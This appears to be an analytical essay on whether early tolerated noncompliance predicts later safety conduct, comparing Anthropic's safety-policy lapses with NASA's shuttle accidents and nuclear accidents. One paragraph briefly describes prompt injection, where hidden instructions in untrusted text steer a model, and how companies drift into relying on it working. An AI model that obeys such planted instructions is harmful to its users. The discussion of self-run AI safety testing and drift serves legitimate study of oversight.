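# Does Lax Compliance at Low Stakes Predict Conduct at High Stakes? Evidence from Regulated Industries and AI Companies

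## The question, and three answers to it

Safety rules for a new technology often come into force before anyone knows how dangerous the technology will become. Governments write some of these rules, and companies write others for themselves, usually because no law yet covers what they make. In the early years most failures do little harm, people skip or bend the rules, and the officials or managers who notice frequently let it go. Some observers think this early record predicts how the same companies will behave once a failure could kill many people. Others think that serious danger changes how companies behave. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where the developers of the most capable systems have written many of the rules they follow.

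A small episode from 2024 shows what is in dispute. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a safety framework, meaning an AI company's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. The policy required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms). A year later the company reviewed its compliance, and *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) listed the lapses. Anthropic had finished one set of tests three days late. It had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests it had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the scores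 may have been slightly low. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, because the three days had gone into improving the tests and the models were still well short of the danger thresholds.

Nobody seems to have thought that a three-day delay made the models of 2024 dangerous. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online post about the revised policy, a critic of the company called its new schedule of full tests every six months "fine for now". The critic worried that later, when models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, a company might still be relying on tests several months old. The critic also accused Anthropic of misdescribing one of its own thresholds, calling the underlying issue "not huge" but thinking it a bad sign that the company did not understand its own policy. The critic withdrew the charge after an Anthropic employee and another reader went back over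 the old wording. The same argument came up again in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed a security requirement about a week before announcing the protections that had to meet it.

### Terms

Noncompliance is failing to do what a law, a regulator's rule or a company's own published policy requires. It becomes tolerated noncompliance when those able to punish or correct it know about it and leave it alone. Anthropic's late tests are hard to classify as tolerated or corrected. The company was both the offender and the only body with the power to correct the offence. It promised to track its compliance better, which is a correction, but it also made the policy's deadline more flexible, which is a correction only if the old deadline was a bad one.

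A low-stakes period is a time when people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a technology's failures cannot cause grave harm. The definition depends on what people believe because that shapes how seriously they take the rules.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the American space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes how people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed, as NASA's engineers did with damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she chose NASA as an example of organizational misconduct, then discovered that the supposed violations had followed the agency's own procedures. Her verdict became "mistake, not misconduct". The engineers had accepted departures from what their own design predicted, and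 the rules allowed them to. People often use the phrase to mean getting away with breaking rules, but rule-breaking is neither necessary nor sufficient for the normalization of deviance.

### Erosion, disposition and reset

On the erosion view, tolerated noncompliance itself causes worse conduct later. Each rule that people skip without consequence makes the next one easier to skip, and newcomers learn to treat skipping as normal. The view predicts that a firm's conduct will worsen the longer the toleration lasts, and that two firms that began alike will come to behave differently if only one of them had a strict inspector. It also predicts that standards will fall across an industry, because rivals can see that skipping rules goes unpunished. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea to AI products in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes with approval in *The Normalization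 of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is concerned with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. In his account, companies let models act on untrusted text, nothing goes wrong most of the time, and they gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". They then mistake the absence of successful attacks for security.

On the disposition view, early noncompliance reveals which firms are careless but does not make their later conduct worse. A firm's conduct relative to its rivals should then stay roughly constant, so the firms that comply least at low stakes should also comply least at high stakes. An industry's conduct at high stakes should depend on its mix of firms, improving when careless ones close and worsening when careless ones enter, however lenient the regulator was at the start.

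On the reset view, visible danger leads to a reset, a sharp and lasting tightening of rules, enforcement and practice, so a firm's early record is of little use in predicting its later conduct. If this view is right, each firm's conduct should change abruptly when the danger becomes plain, and formerly lax and formerly strict firms should then look much alike. The change should come at about the same time across an industry, including at firms that had no accident themselves.

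Anthropic's policy comes close to a reset planned in advance. The company describes its principle as "safeguards that scale with potential risks", and in 2024 it kept all its models at the second of a rising series of safety levels. Stricter protections were to follow once a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A test result triggers the tightening, so the company does not have to wait for an accident. But the reset depends on those tests, and the lapses of 2024 were in testing, so someone who trusts the reset view has, if anything, more reason than others to be concerned about them.

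### What a missed rule can reveal

Whether an early lapse predicts later conduct is a different question from whether it causes that conduct. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose that half the firms in an industry are careless and half are careful. In an initial low-stakes period, careless firms miss a certain rule 60% of the time and careful firms 20% of the time, so out of 100 firms, 30 careless ones and 10 careful ones will miss it. If we know only that a firm missed the rule, the chance that it is careless is 30 in 40, or 75%, up from 50%. Suppose also that careless firms later breach a high-stakes rule 40% of the time and careful firms 5% of the time. The expected breach rate is then 22.5% for a firm picked at random and 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 31%, for a firm that missed the low-stakes rule. The miss is real but modest evidence, because more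 than two thirds of the firms that missed the low-stakes rule will still comply with the high-stakes one.

Much depends on which rule the firm missed. If it was a fussy rule that even careful firms miss half the time, 30 careless and 25 careful firms miss it. Missing the rule then raises the chance that a firm is careless only to about 55%, and its expected breach rate only to about 24%. A test finished three days late, with the extra time spent improving it, looks like this kind of miss.

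In the example so far, missing the early rule does not affect a firm's later conduct. In a second hypothetical industry, all firms start out identical, 40% happen to miss the early rule, and getting away with it raises a firm's later breach rate from about 17% to about 31%. The early and later records would show the same pattern as before. The two industries differ only in what happens if a regulator steps in early.

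| Invented industry | Later breach rate, all firms | Firms that missed the early rule | Firms that kept it | All firms, had a regulator enforced the early rule on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition: careless and careful firms | 22.5% | 31% | 17% | 22.5% |
| Disposition, but careful firms skip the early rule half the time | 22.5% | 24% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Erosion: identical firms, harmed by getting away with a miss | 22.5% | 31% | 17% | 17% |
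| Reset: danger brings careless and careful firms alike to 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Under disposition, early enforcement doesn't improve later safety, and it removes information, because every firm would then have a clean record and nobody could tell which ones were careless. Under erosion, the same enforcement prevents about a quarter of the later breaches. After a full reset, the record doesn't help predict later conduct, however informative it was before.

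Criminologists have worked on the same puzzle for individual offenders, whose past crimes reliably predict their later ones. Nagin and Paternoster (2000), in *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, set out two explanations. Under population heterogeneity, a stable trait that varies between people, such as self-control, produces both the early and the late offences, and the offences do not cause one another. Under state dependence, offending itself makes later offending more likely, because it weakens constraints and strengthens the incentives to offend again. These are the disposition and erosion views applied to individuals, and either can explain the same correlation between past and present crime.

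Another weakness of applying the calculation to companies is that it assumes an observer sees every miss. Anthropic's lapses became public because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. A company that never audits itself will show a cleaner record. A long list of known misses can therefore reflect candour as well as carelessness, which suggest opposite things about how a company will act when the stakes are high.

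### The argument that AI companies are drifting

The fullest statement of the erosion view for AI is *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published by Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues in September 2026. They compare AI companies with the organizations behind three disasters: the *Challenger* accident, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier theory, and argue that all four are now at work in AI.

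Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and eventually shifts the burden of proof from those who want to go ahead to those who urge caution. For AI, Barkett and colleagues point to competition among a handful of companies and to the rivalry between the United States and China. False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety; each model released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for a stricter standard for the next one. Vaughan's term structural secrecy describes warnings that never reach the people able to act on them because of how an organization divides its work, even though no one is hiding anything. In AI, the evidence for this is mainly the public departures of safety researchers who said that their companies put products first. Independent oversight erodes when regulators and industry grow close. AI companies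 mostly define, run and enforce their own safety tests, and Barkett and colleagues liken this to Boeing, whose own employees did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

They argue that normalization works through rule-following, so a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. If so, counting broken rules misses much of the drift, because a company that rewrites its rules to fit its practice never breaks them. Anyone using compliance records to predict conduct therefore needs to examine rule changes as closely as breaches.

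The evidence for drift in AI is much weaker than the evidence for the mechanisms that could cause it. Competitive pressure, divided organizations and self-set tests could lead to drift, but many firms have faced pressure and division without a disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede most of this, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that the departures and policy revisions also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions. They also grant that people in AI discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness helps while the structure stays the same.

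They do propose a way to tell learning from normalization. Researchers would collect successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks, code the direction of each change, and compare the timing of the changes with events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalizing, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

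The proposed test is a good idea but hard to carry out, as Anthropic's 2024 revision shows. The original policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead recklessly, and only in consultation with governments. The new one allowed Anthropic to consider lower safeguards if any other leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government for regulation. Under the test, that change counts towards normalization.

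The longer interval between tests is harder to score. It is plainly more permissive, but Anthropic said a three-month cycle had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing better. A learning organization would give that reason, but a drifting one might also give it sincerely. NASA's engineers, for example, had an analysis behind each decision to fly. The events are no easier to sort than the revisions, because a rival's release of a stronger model is both a competitive event and new information about what models can do.

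### Why a list of disasters cannot settle the matter

Much writing on normalization starts with catastrophes and works backwards. *The Normalization of Deviance*, an essay on an Emory University blog, gives a strong version of the usual claim, that catastrophes in every industry are "virtually always preceded by a lengthy period" of departures from rules and procedures. That may well be true, but it does not show that departures lead to catastrophe, or even that they make one more likely.

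In an invented industry of 1,000 firms, 800 were lax in their early years and 200 were strict. Ten firms had a disaster, eight of them lax and two strict. An investigator who studies only those ten will find that 80% had been lax early on, and may conclude that laxity is the cause. Yet the disaster rate was 1% in both groups. The investigator can't see this without also counting the firms that had no disaster, 792 of them lax and 198 strict. If every firm had been lax, laxity would have preceded every disaster but could not have explained why some firms had one and others didn't.

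Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their cases for their records, and that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry examined, from oil and gas to health care. If normalization is that common, it must also occur in many organizations that never have a catastrophe, and finding it in AI companies would then be weak evidence of where they are heading.

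The evidence depends on disasters. Vaughan could reconstruct nearly a decade of decisions at NASA because a presidential commission had forced the agency to hand over its files, and more than 122,000 pages of them ended up in the National Archives. A company that hasn't had a disaster has no reason to open its files like that. Barkett and colleagues propose also collecting testimony from researchers who have left AI companies, but this too is a selected sample, since people who leave over safety have more reason to speak publicly than people who stay because they are satisfied.

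Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, points out that research seldom asks why, of two complex organizations doing similar work under similar constraints, one fails catastrophically and the other stays safe. Vaughan's "negative case" was American air traffic control, which, like NASA, was a government agency short of money, working to deadlines and moving people through the sky. Controllers there also departed from the standard, improvising when national rules and equipment did not suit local airspace. Unlike Barkett and colleagues, who treat the informal workarounds at Three Mile Island as normalized deviance, Vaughan treats the controllers' improvisation as repair that helped keep the system safe, though someone who had studied only disasters would have taken it for a warning sign.

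Comparing two organizations cannot establish how often laxity leads to bad outcomes, and these two differed in more than their outcomes. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, while airliners were a standardized technology. Controllers had a union and, from the 1990s, a legal right to a say in new equipment, and NASA's engineers had neither. Vaughan also chose air traffic control because it was already known to be mostly safe, so she selected this case by its outcome too. A fair test would pick firms before anyone knew how they would fare, record their early breaches, and keep following them once their mistakes could do serious harm.

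## NASA before and after the Challenger accident

Nobody has run that kind of test on space agencies, but NASA comes closer to allowing one than most organizations do. Its written records are unusually extensive, and it lost two shuttles seventeen years apart, *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 and *Columbia* on 1 February 2003, each with seven people aboard. Researchers can therefore trace how one safety standard loosened before a disaster and whether the disaster tightened it permanently.

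### How damaged seals became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the launch pad. Each booster was made of steel segments, and at every joint two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were meant to keep the burning gas inside. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, put a layer of putty in front of the rings and did not expect hot gas to reach them. Most of what we know about what became of that expectation comes from the Presidential Commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

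The first warning came in a 1977 test, when engineers pressurized a booster case with water and the joint opened instead of closing. This meant the rings could lose their seal just as the pressure rose. Marshall's engineers wanted design changes, while Thiokol's thought the problem was minor. NASA settled for thicker shims and larger rings, and in November 1980 it classified the joint as 1R, meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle but that the second ring provided a backup. The engineers who wrote the classification admitted in it that they did not know whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after the pressure had passed 40% of its maximum.

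On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, a primary O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in a field joint, the type of joint that crews assemble at the launch site and that later failed on *Challenger*. Nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level review before the third flight, and Marshall did not log it with its other anomalies.

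In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and removed the R from the joint's criticality rating. On paper, the failure of one ring now meant the loss of the vehicle and crew. The shuttle programme required a backup in such systems, so the joint no longer met its requirements. NASA headquarters waived the requirement on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this and told the Commission that people had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Managers still assumed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

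After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found damaged O-rings in two joints. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of about 5%. NASA approved the next mission on that basis, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Any erosion had until then been a departure from the design, but NASA now permitted a certain amount.

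Damage to the rings then became routine. The Commission's list of the 24 flights before *Challenger* shows erosion, heating or escaping gas at the rings on 14 of them. Two of the first nine flights had such damage, compared with 12 of the next 15, although the boosters from one of the first nine sank before anyone could inspect them. The damage reached field joints on seven of the 14 flights. On the other seven it was at the nozzle joints, and two of those flights also had damage at the igniter joints.

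Part of the increase came from a safety check. Before each flight, workers forced air into the joint to confirm that the rings sealed, and NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty, and during launch the holes focused jets of hot gas on the rings. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure went up. NASA and Thiokol both understood the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because it gave them more confidence that the rings had sealed.

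The two most serious warnings came in 1985. In January, a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and black soot got past the first ring in two field joints. Thiokol named the cold as a factor but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's shuttle managers heard an 18-page analysis of the problem, but the version that reached the top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature.

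Then, in June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the second ring had begun to burn. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a formal flag for a problem serious enough to justify stopping a flight. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. He reasoned that the 100-pound leak test on that joint had let a bad ring pass, and that the 200-pound test would catch one.

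In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters the whole history of the damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix. The Commission judged that headquarters heard enough that day to require a correction before the next launch. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer on the seal team, had already warned his vice president in writing that a field joint could fail and kill a crew, and by October he was complaining that management was not supporting the team. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, though nobody had solved it. When Rogers asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had written the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 someone marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called that an error and said the constraint still applied and he had waived it again, but *Challenger* flew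 five days later with no record of the constraint or the waiver.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the engineers were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

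Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. According to testimony before the Commission, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about eleven o'clock Thiokol recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the rings.

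Normally a contractor had to show Marshall that its hardware was ready. Lund later testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the engineers could not prove it.

They might have come closer with data they already had. That night both sides compared only the flights with damaged field-joint rings, and one of those had launched at 75°F, which seemed to rule out cold as the explanation. Studying only the firms that had disasters is the same error. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found field-joint damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder and on three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F.

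### A gamble or a mistake?

The usual explanation in 1986 was that managers had knowingly put schedule ahead of safety. The Commission came close to this view, finding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer, and that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the verdict was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The evidence for this account is the pressure on NASA to fly more often with less money, the engineers' written warnings, the repeated waivers and the testimony about the final teleconference. *Astronomy* magazine recalls another popular explanation, groupthink, in which a close-knit team suppresses its doubts. Groupthink does not fit the teleconference well, because Thiokol's engineers argued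 for hours.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the result of nine years of work, rejects the usual explanation, though she too had started from it. She used NASA's own documents and transcripts of 160 interviews conducted by government investigators, mostly with people who had never testified in public. She reconstructed the decisions in order and asked what each one meant to the people who made it.

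Several pieces of evidence meant something different inside NASA from what the Commission took them to mean. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared the managers to people playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other parts of the shuttle and traced them to a 1981 procedure that told engineers to state the remaining risks and decide whether they could accept them. Commissioners also took "waiving" a constraint to mean ignoring it, but a NASA waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review.

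Vaughan also found that, of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the Commission had called only the seven who opposed the launch and none of those in favour. The presence of engineers in favour seems to conflict with Boisjoly's testimony that he never heard an engineer speak for launching. The engineers who objected that night had earlier agreed that the seals were an acceptable risk, and had helped to write the analyses supporting that judgment. They had also once delayed a launch by two months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that NASA would not tolerate delay.

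In Vaughan's reconstruction, engineers for years repeatedly saw damage, reported it as a possible danger, analysed it and declared it acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The damage accepted on one flight became the standard for the next, so nobody ever had to approve the whole increase from no erosion to a lot of it. Schedule and money mattered because engineers had learned to treat compromise among cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. One booster manager told Vaughan that "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," and that he had spent far more time on parachute problems because a booster that sank cost money.

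Her case has weak points. She accuses the Commission of misreporting a 1977 memo by the Marshall engineer Leon Ray as a condemnation of the joint's design, when he had written that making "no change" to the joint was unacceptable. But the Commission's detailed chapter quotes Ray correctly, and only its opening summary is imprecise. She correctly reads "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's 1985 memo as a bureaucratic category, but in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. When she sent him her draft, he objected, "You make us sound like puppets."

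The rules were also not quite as lenient as she suggests. Under Marshall's own 1980 definition, a launch constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy applied an easier test by asking whether the damage fell within past experience and earlier analysis. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to Aldrich's level, but it did not.

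The record up to the spring of 1985 supports Vaughan's account. The people best placed to object had examined the damage and signed the analyses. The last seven months before the accident are harder to explain as innocent routine, because by then a ring had failed outright and one of the contractor's engineers had predicted deaths. Even so, the Commission did not identify any manager who expected the seal to fail and approved the launch anyway. Most likely, managers believed the safety margin was adequate, and schedule pressure made them slow to question it.

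### What the case says about tolerated noncompliance

NASA's rule violations between 1981 and the middle of 1985 amounted to a few missed reports and little else. The agency loosened the standard through analyses, reclassifications and a signed waiver, all of which the rules allowed. *Challenger* is therefore poor evidence that people who get away with breaking rules go on to break worse ones. Writers who use Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" for that claim need other evidence, though Vaughan does think the process can help explain misconduct where it occurs.

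The case supports a version of the erosion view in which the standard weakens while compliance with it stays high. Its closest example of tolerated noncompliance is the 1983 waiver. The joint did not meet a written requirement, and the officials who could have enforced the requirement knew this and signed a waiver that left the joint unchanged. A regulator or historian looking for early signs would do better to count such exceptions than violations, and to record who approved them, whether they ever expired, and how far up the organization they were reported.

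NASA's early shuttle years were low-stakes only in a limited sense. Everyone knew that a shuttle accident could kill the crew, and from December 1982 official documents listed the booster joint that later failed on Challenger among the parts that could cause such an accident. But over 700 parts had the same classification, and the people in charge did not believe that this joint was about to fail.

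### The reforms, and the foam

*Challenger* is a good test of whether visible danger resets conduct, since millions of people saw the shuttle break up. NASA grounded the fleet for 32 months while engineers redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters. The agency set up a new safety office at headquarters and moved control of the programme there from the field centers. The White House took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, which eased the schedule. The shuttle then flew 87 times without losing a crew, and no later shuttle was lost to a seal failure.

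The change did not reach far beyond the seals. In 1996 Vaughan warned at the end of her book that budget cuts had returned, that few senior people from the time of *Challenger* remained, and that "history repeats". By then, insulating foam from the shuttle's external fuel tank had long been breaking off during launch and damaging the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The design requirements did not allow such debris, yet the tank shed foam on more than 80% of the flights for which usable pictures existed. Because the orbiters kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the dents as damage to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study but did not classify the event as a formal anomaly, and they launched again before the study was due.

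*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam the size of a briefcase struck its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but managers turned the requests down because they believed foam could not do serious harm. The foam had made a hole in the wing's leading edge. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days after launch, hot gas got in through the hole and the shuttle broke up.

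The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification", and that the safety staff meant to provide checks and balances had kept silent. NASA had arguably handled the foam worse than it handled damaged rings before 1986, when a calculation at least supported each decision to fly. The foam is also closer to tolerated noncompliance than the rings were, because every strike departed from a written requirement and managers let the strikes continue. The board concluded that the organizational failures behind *Challenger* had returned. It traced both accidents to political and budget decisions, the structure of the agency and its safety system, and the way managers interpreted warnings. Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's statement that NASA's culture "had as much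 to do with this accident as the foam".

Vaughan's theory and the board's finding are less independent than they look. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. Her 1996 warning is better evidence because she published it before the loss of *Columbia*, though she gave no date and any serious accident would have seemed to confirm it. NASA lost one shuttle in the 25 flights up to *Challenger* and one in the next 88, which suggests some improvement, but two accidents are too few to measure a rate.

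After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA fixed the part that had failed but went on treating other surprises much as it had treated the O-rings. Personnel had changed by 2003, so the careless individuals whom the disposition view might blame cannot explain the repetition, though a lasting weakness in the agency could. The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident predicted that NASA would be scrupulous while the memory of the accident was fresh and less so afterward, so it asked for changes in organization as well as in hardware.

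### Starliner and Artemis II

NASA's handling of Boeing's Starliner capsule shows how the agency behaved two decades later. NASA paid Boeing to develop Starliner, and SpaceX to develop Dragon, to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Starliner's first test flight, in 2019, carried no crew and failed to reach the station. NASA declared it a "high visibility close call", a label for events that could have become serious accidents and need investigation. On the second uncrewed test, in 2022, Starliner reached the station, but several thrusters failed on the way.

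In June 2024 two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule. The capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station, then regained it and docked. Its mission was planned to last eight to fourteen days but lasted 93 while engineers argued over whether the thrusters were reliable. NASA then brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home in a Dragon in March 2025.

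In February 2026 NASA published the findings of an independent investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, said that the agency had let its wish for two working providers influence engineering and operational decisions. According to The Space Review, he also said that the inquiries into the two uncrewed flights had often stopped short of the direct cause, applied a fix, or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". NASA had responded in much the same way to the early O-ring damage, and had kept flying the shuttle.

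According to SpaceQ's summary of the report, Starliner's propulsion system also lacked a required level of backup for the engine burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The flaw dated from early in the design, but NASA and Boeing discovered it only shortly before the crewed launch and went ahead with the flight. Many of the people investigators interviewed thought leaders at both organizations were too tolerant of risk and dismissed dissent.

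In NASA's favor, it refused to put the astronauts back in Starliner, a capsule it did not understand, even though this hurt Boeing and disrupted the agency's own plans. In January 1986, doubts about the Challenger launch never reached the officials who could have stopped it. This time the doubts reached the officials in charge, and they chose caution. Aerospace America reports that Isaacman, the new administrator, has ruled out another crew on Starliner until engineers understand the technical causes and correct them. A new administrator can admit the agency's mistakes more easily than the old one could, but NASA made this admission even though no one had died.

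The argument over Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight around the Moon since the Apollo programme, concerned its heat shield. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned in 2022, engineers found that charred material had broken off its shield in more than a hundred places, which their models had not predicted. After two years of work, NASA said that gas had built up inside the material during the capsule's long, skipping re-entry and cracked it. NASA kept the same kind of shield, already fitted to the Artemis II capsule, but changed the return path so that the shield would heat differently.

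Critics including Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, argued in early 2026 that NASA still could not predict how the cracks would behave and was reasoning as it had before *Challenger* and *Columbia*. NASA replied that ground tests had reproduced the cracking and that the new path avoided the conditions that caused it. It also said that the Artemis I cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, so a crew would have been safe. Isaacman met critics and agency engineers in January 2026 and afterward expressed full confidence in the shield.

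The claim that a crew would have been safe on Artemis I is the weakest part of that defence, because NASA could have said the same after every flight with damaged O-rings before *Challenger*. The stronger parts are that NASA looked for a cause before it put people on board, changed the flight in response, and let outsiders raise their objections with the head of the agency. A safe landing does not show who was right, since shuttles with damaged seals landed safely fourteen times.

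## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

At NASA, the causes of the *Challenger* accident returned within seventeen years. The American nuclear power industry is usually cited as the opposite case. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the country, rules became stricter, and decades passed without a similar accident. No industry offers stronger evidence that an accident can lead to lasting change in conduct, so the weaknesses in this case matter.

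### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Nuclear work went through a smaller reset before there was an industry. In the 1940s, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico needed to know how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, an amount called the critical mass. One method was to build up neutron-reflecting material around the metal by hand and stop just before the metal went critical. Between February 1945 and May 1946, four experiments went further than intended. The first two killed nobody, and according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a technical history, the laboratory did not count them as accidents at the time.

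On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone late at night, dropped a brick of tungsten carbide onto a plutonium sphere and received a dose of radiation that killed him 28 days later. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant 1996) records that the laboratory responded by banning solo work on hazardous experiments, but people continued to assemble them by hand. On 21 May 1946 a colleague asked Louis Slotin, who led the critical-assembly group, to demonstrate the procedure. Slotin used the same plutonium and propped up half of a beryllium shell with a screwdriver. The shell slipped, and he died nine days later. The deputy director then stopped all assembly by hand until the laboratory had a building where it could be done by remote control.

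Daghlian's death did not prevent a second fatal accident. Wartime urgency may help explain his accident but not Slotin's, because Japan had surrendered more than eight months before Slotin's. Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote a week afterwards that the experimenters had "nominally complied with" the existing rules. He doubted that new rules would prevent more accidents, and suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous.

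This reform probably lasted because remote control does not depend on anyone staying calm. Only one later experimental accident of this kind has been fatal in the United States, the 1961 accident at the SL-1 reactor, which killed three men. People who handled the same metals for other purposes learned the lesson more slowly. In 1958 a chemical operator at Los Alamos died after plutonium went critical in a mixing tank.

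### Three Mile Island and the warnings before it

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should when pressure rises, and then failed to close. A lamp in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and feared overfilling it. They cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. Much of the core was left uncovered, and later examination showed that about half of the core had melted.

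Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but this did no serious harm because the reactor was at 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. *The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes the warnings that followed. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, raised the same danger in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, did so independently. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC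 told the utilities. People raised and studied safety questions, but nobody was responsible for making sure they were resolved.

Unlike NASA before 1986, the plant had also plainly broken its own rules. The relief valve had been leaking, and a written procedure required operators to shut the backup valve once the pipe behind the relief valve passed 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks, but the operators had left the backup valve open. An NRC audit had also found faulty radiation monitors months before the accident, and the utility had not repaired them. The monitors are an example of tolerated noncompliance, though they did not cause the accident. The hot pipe matters more because operators used to high readings had less reason to take one as a sign that the relief valve was open.

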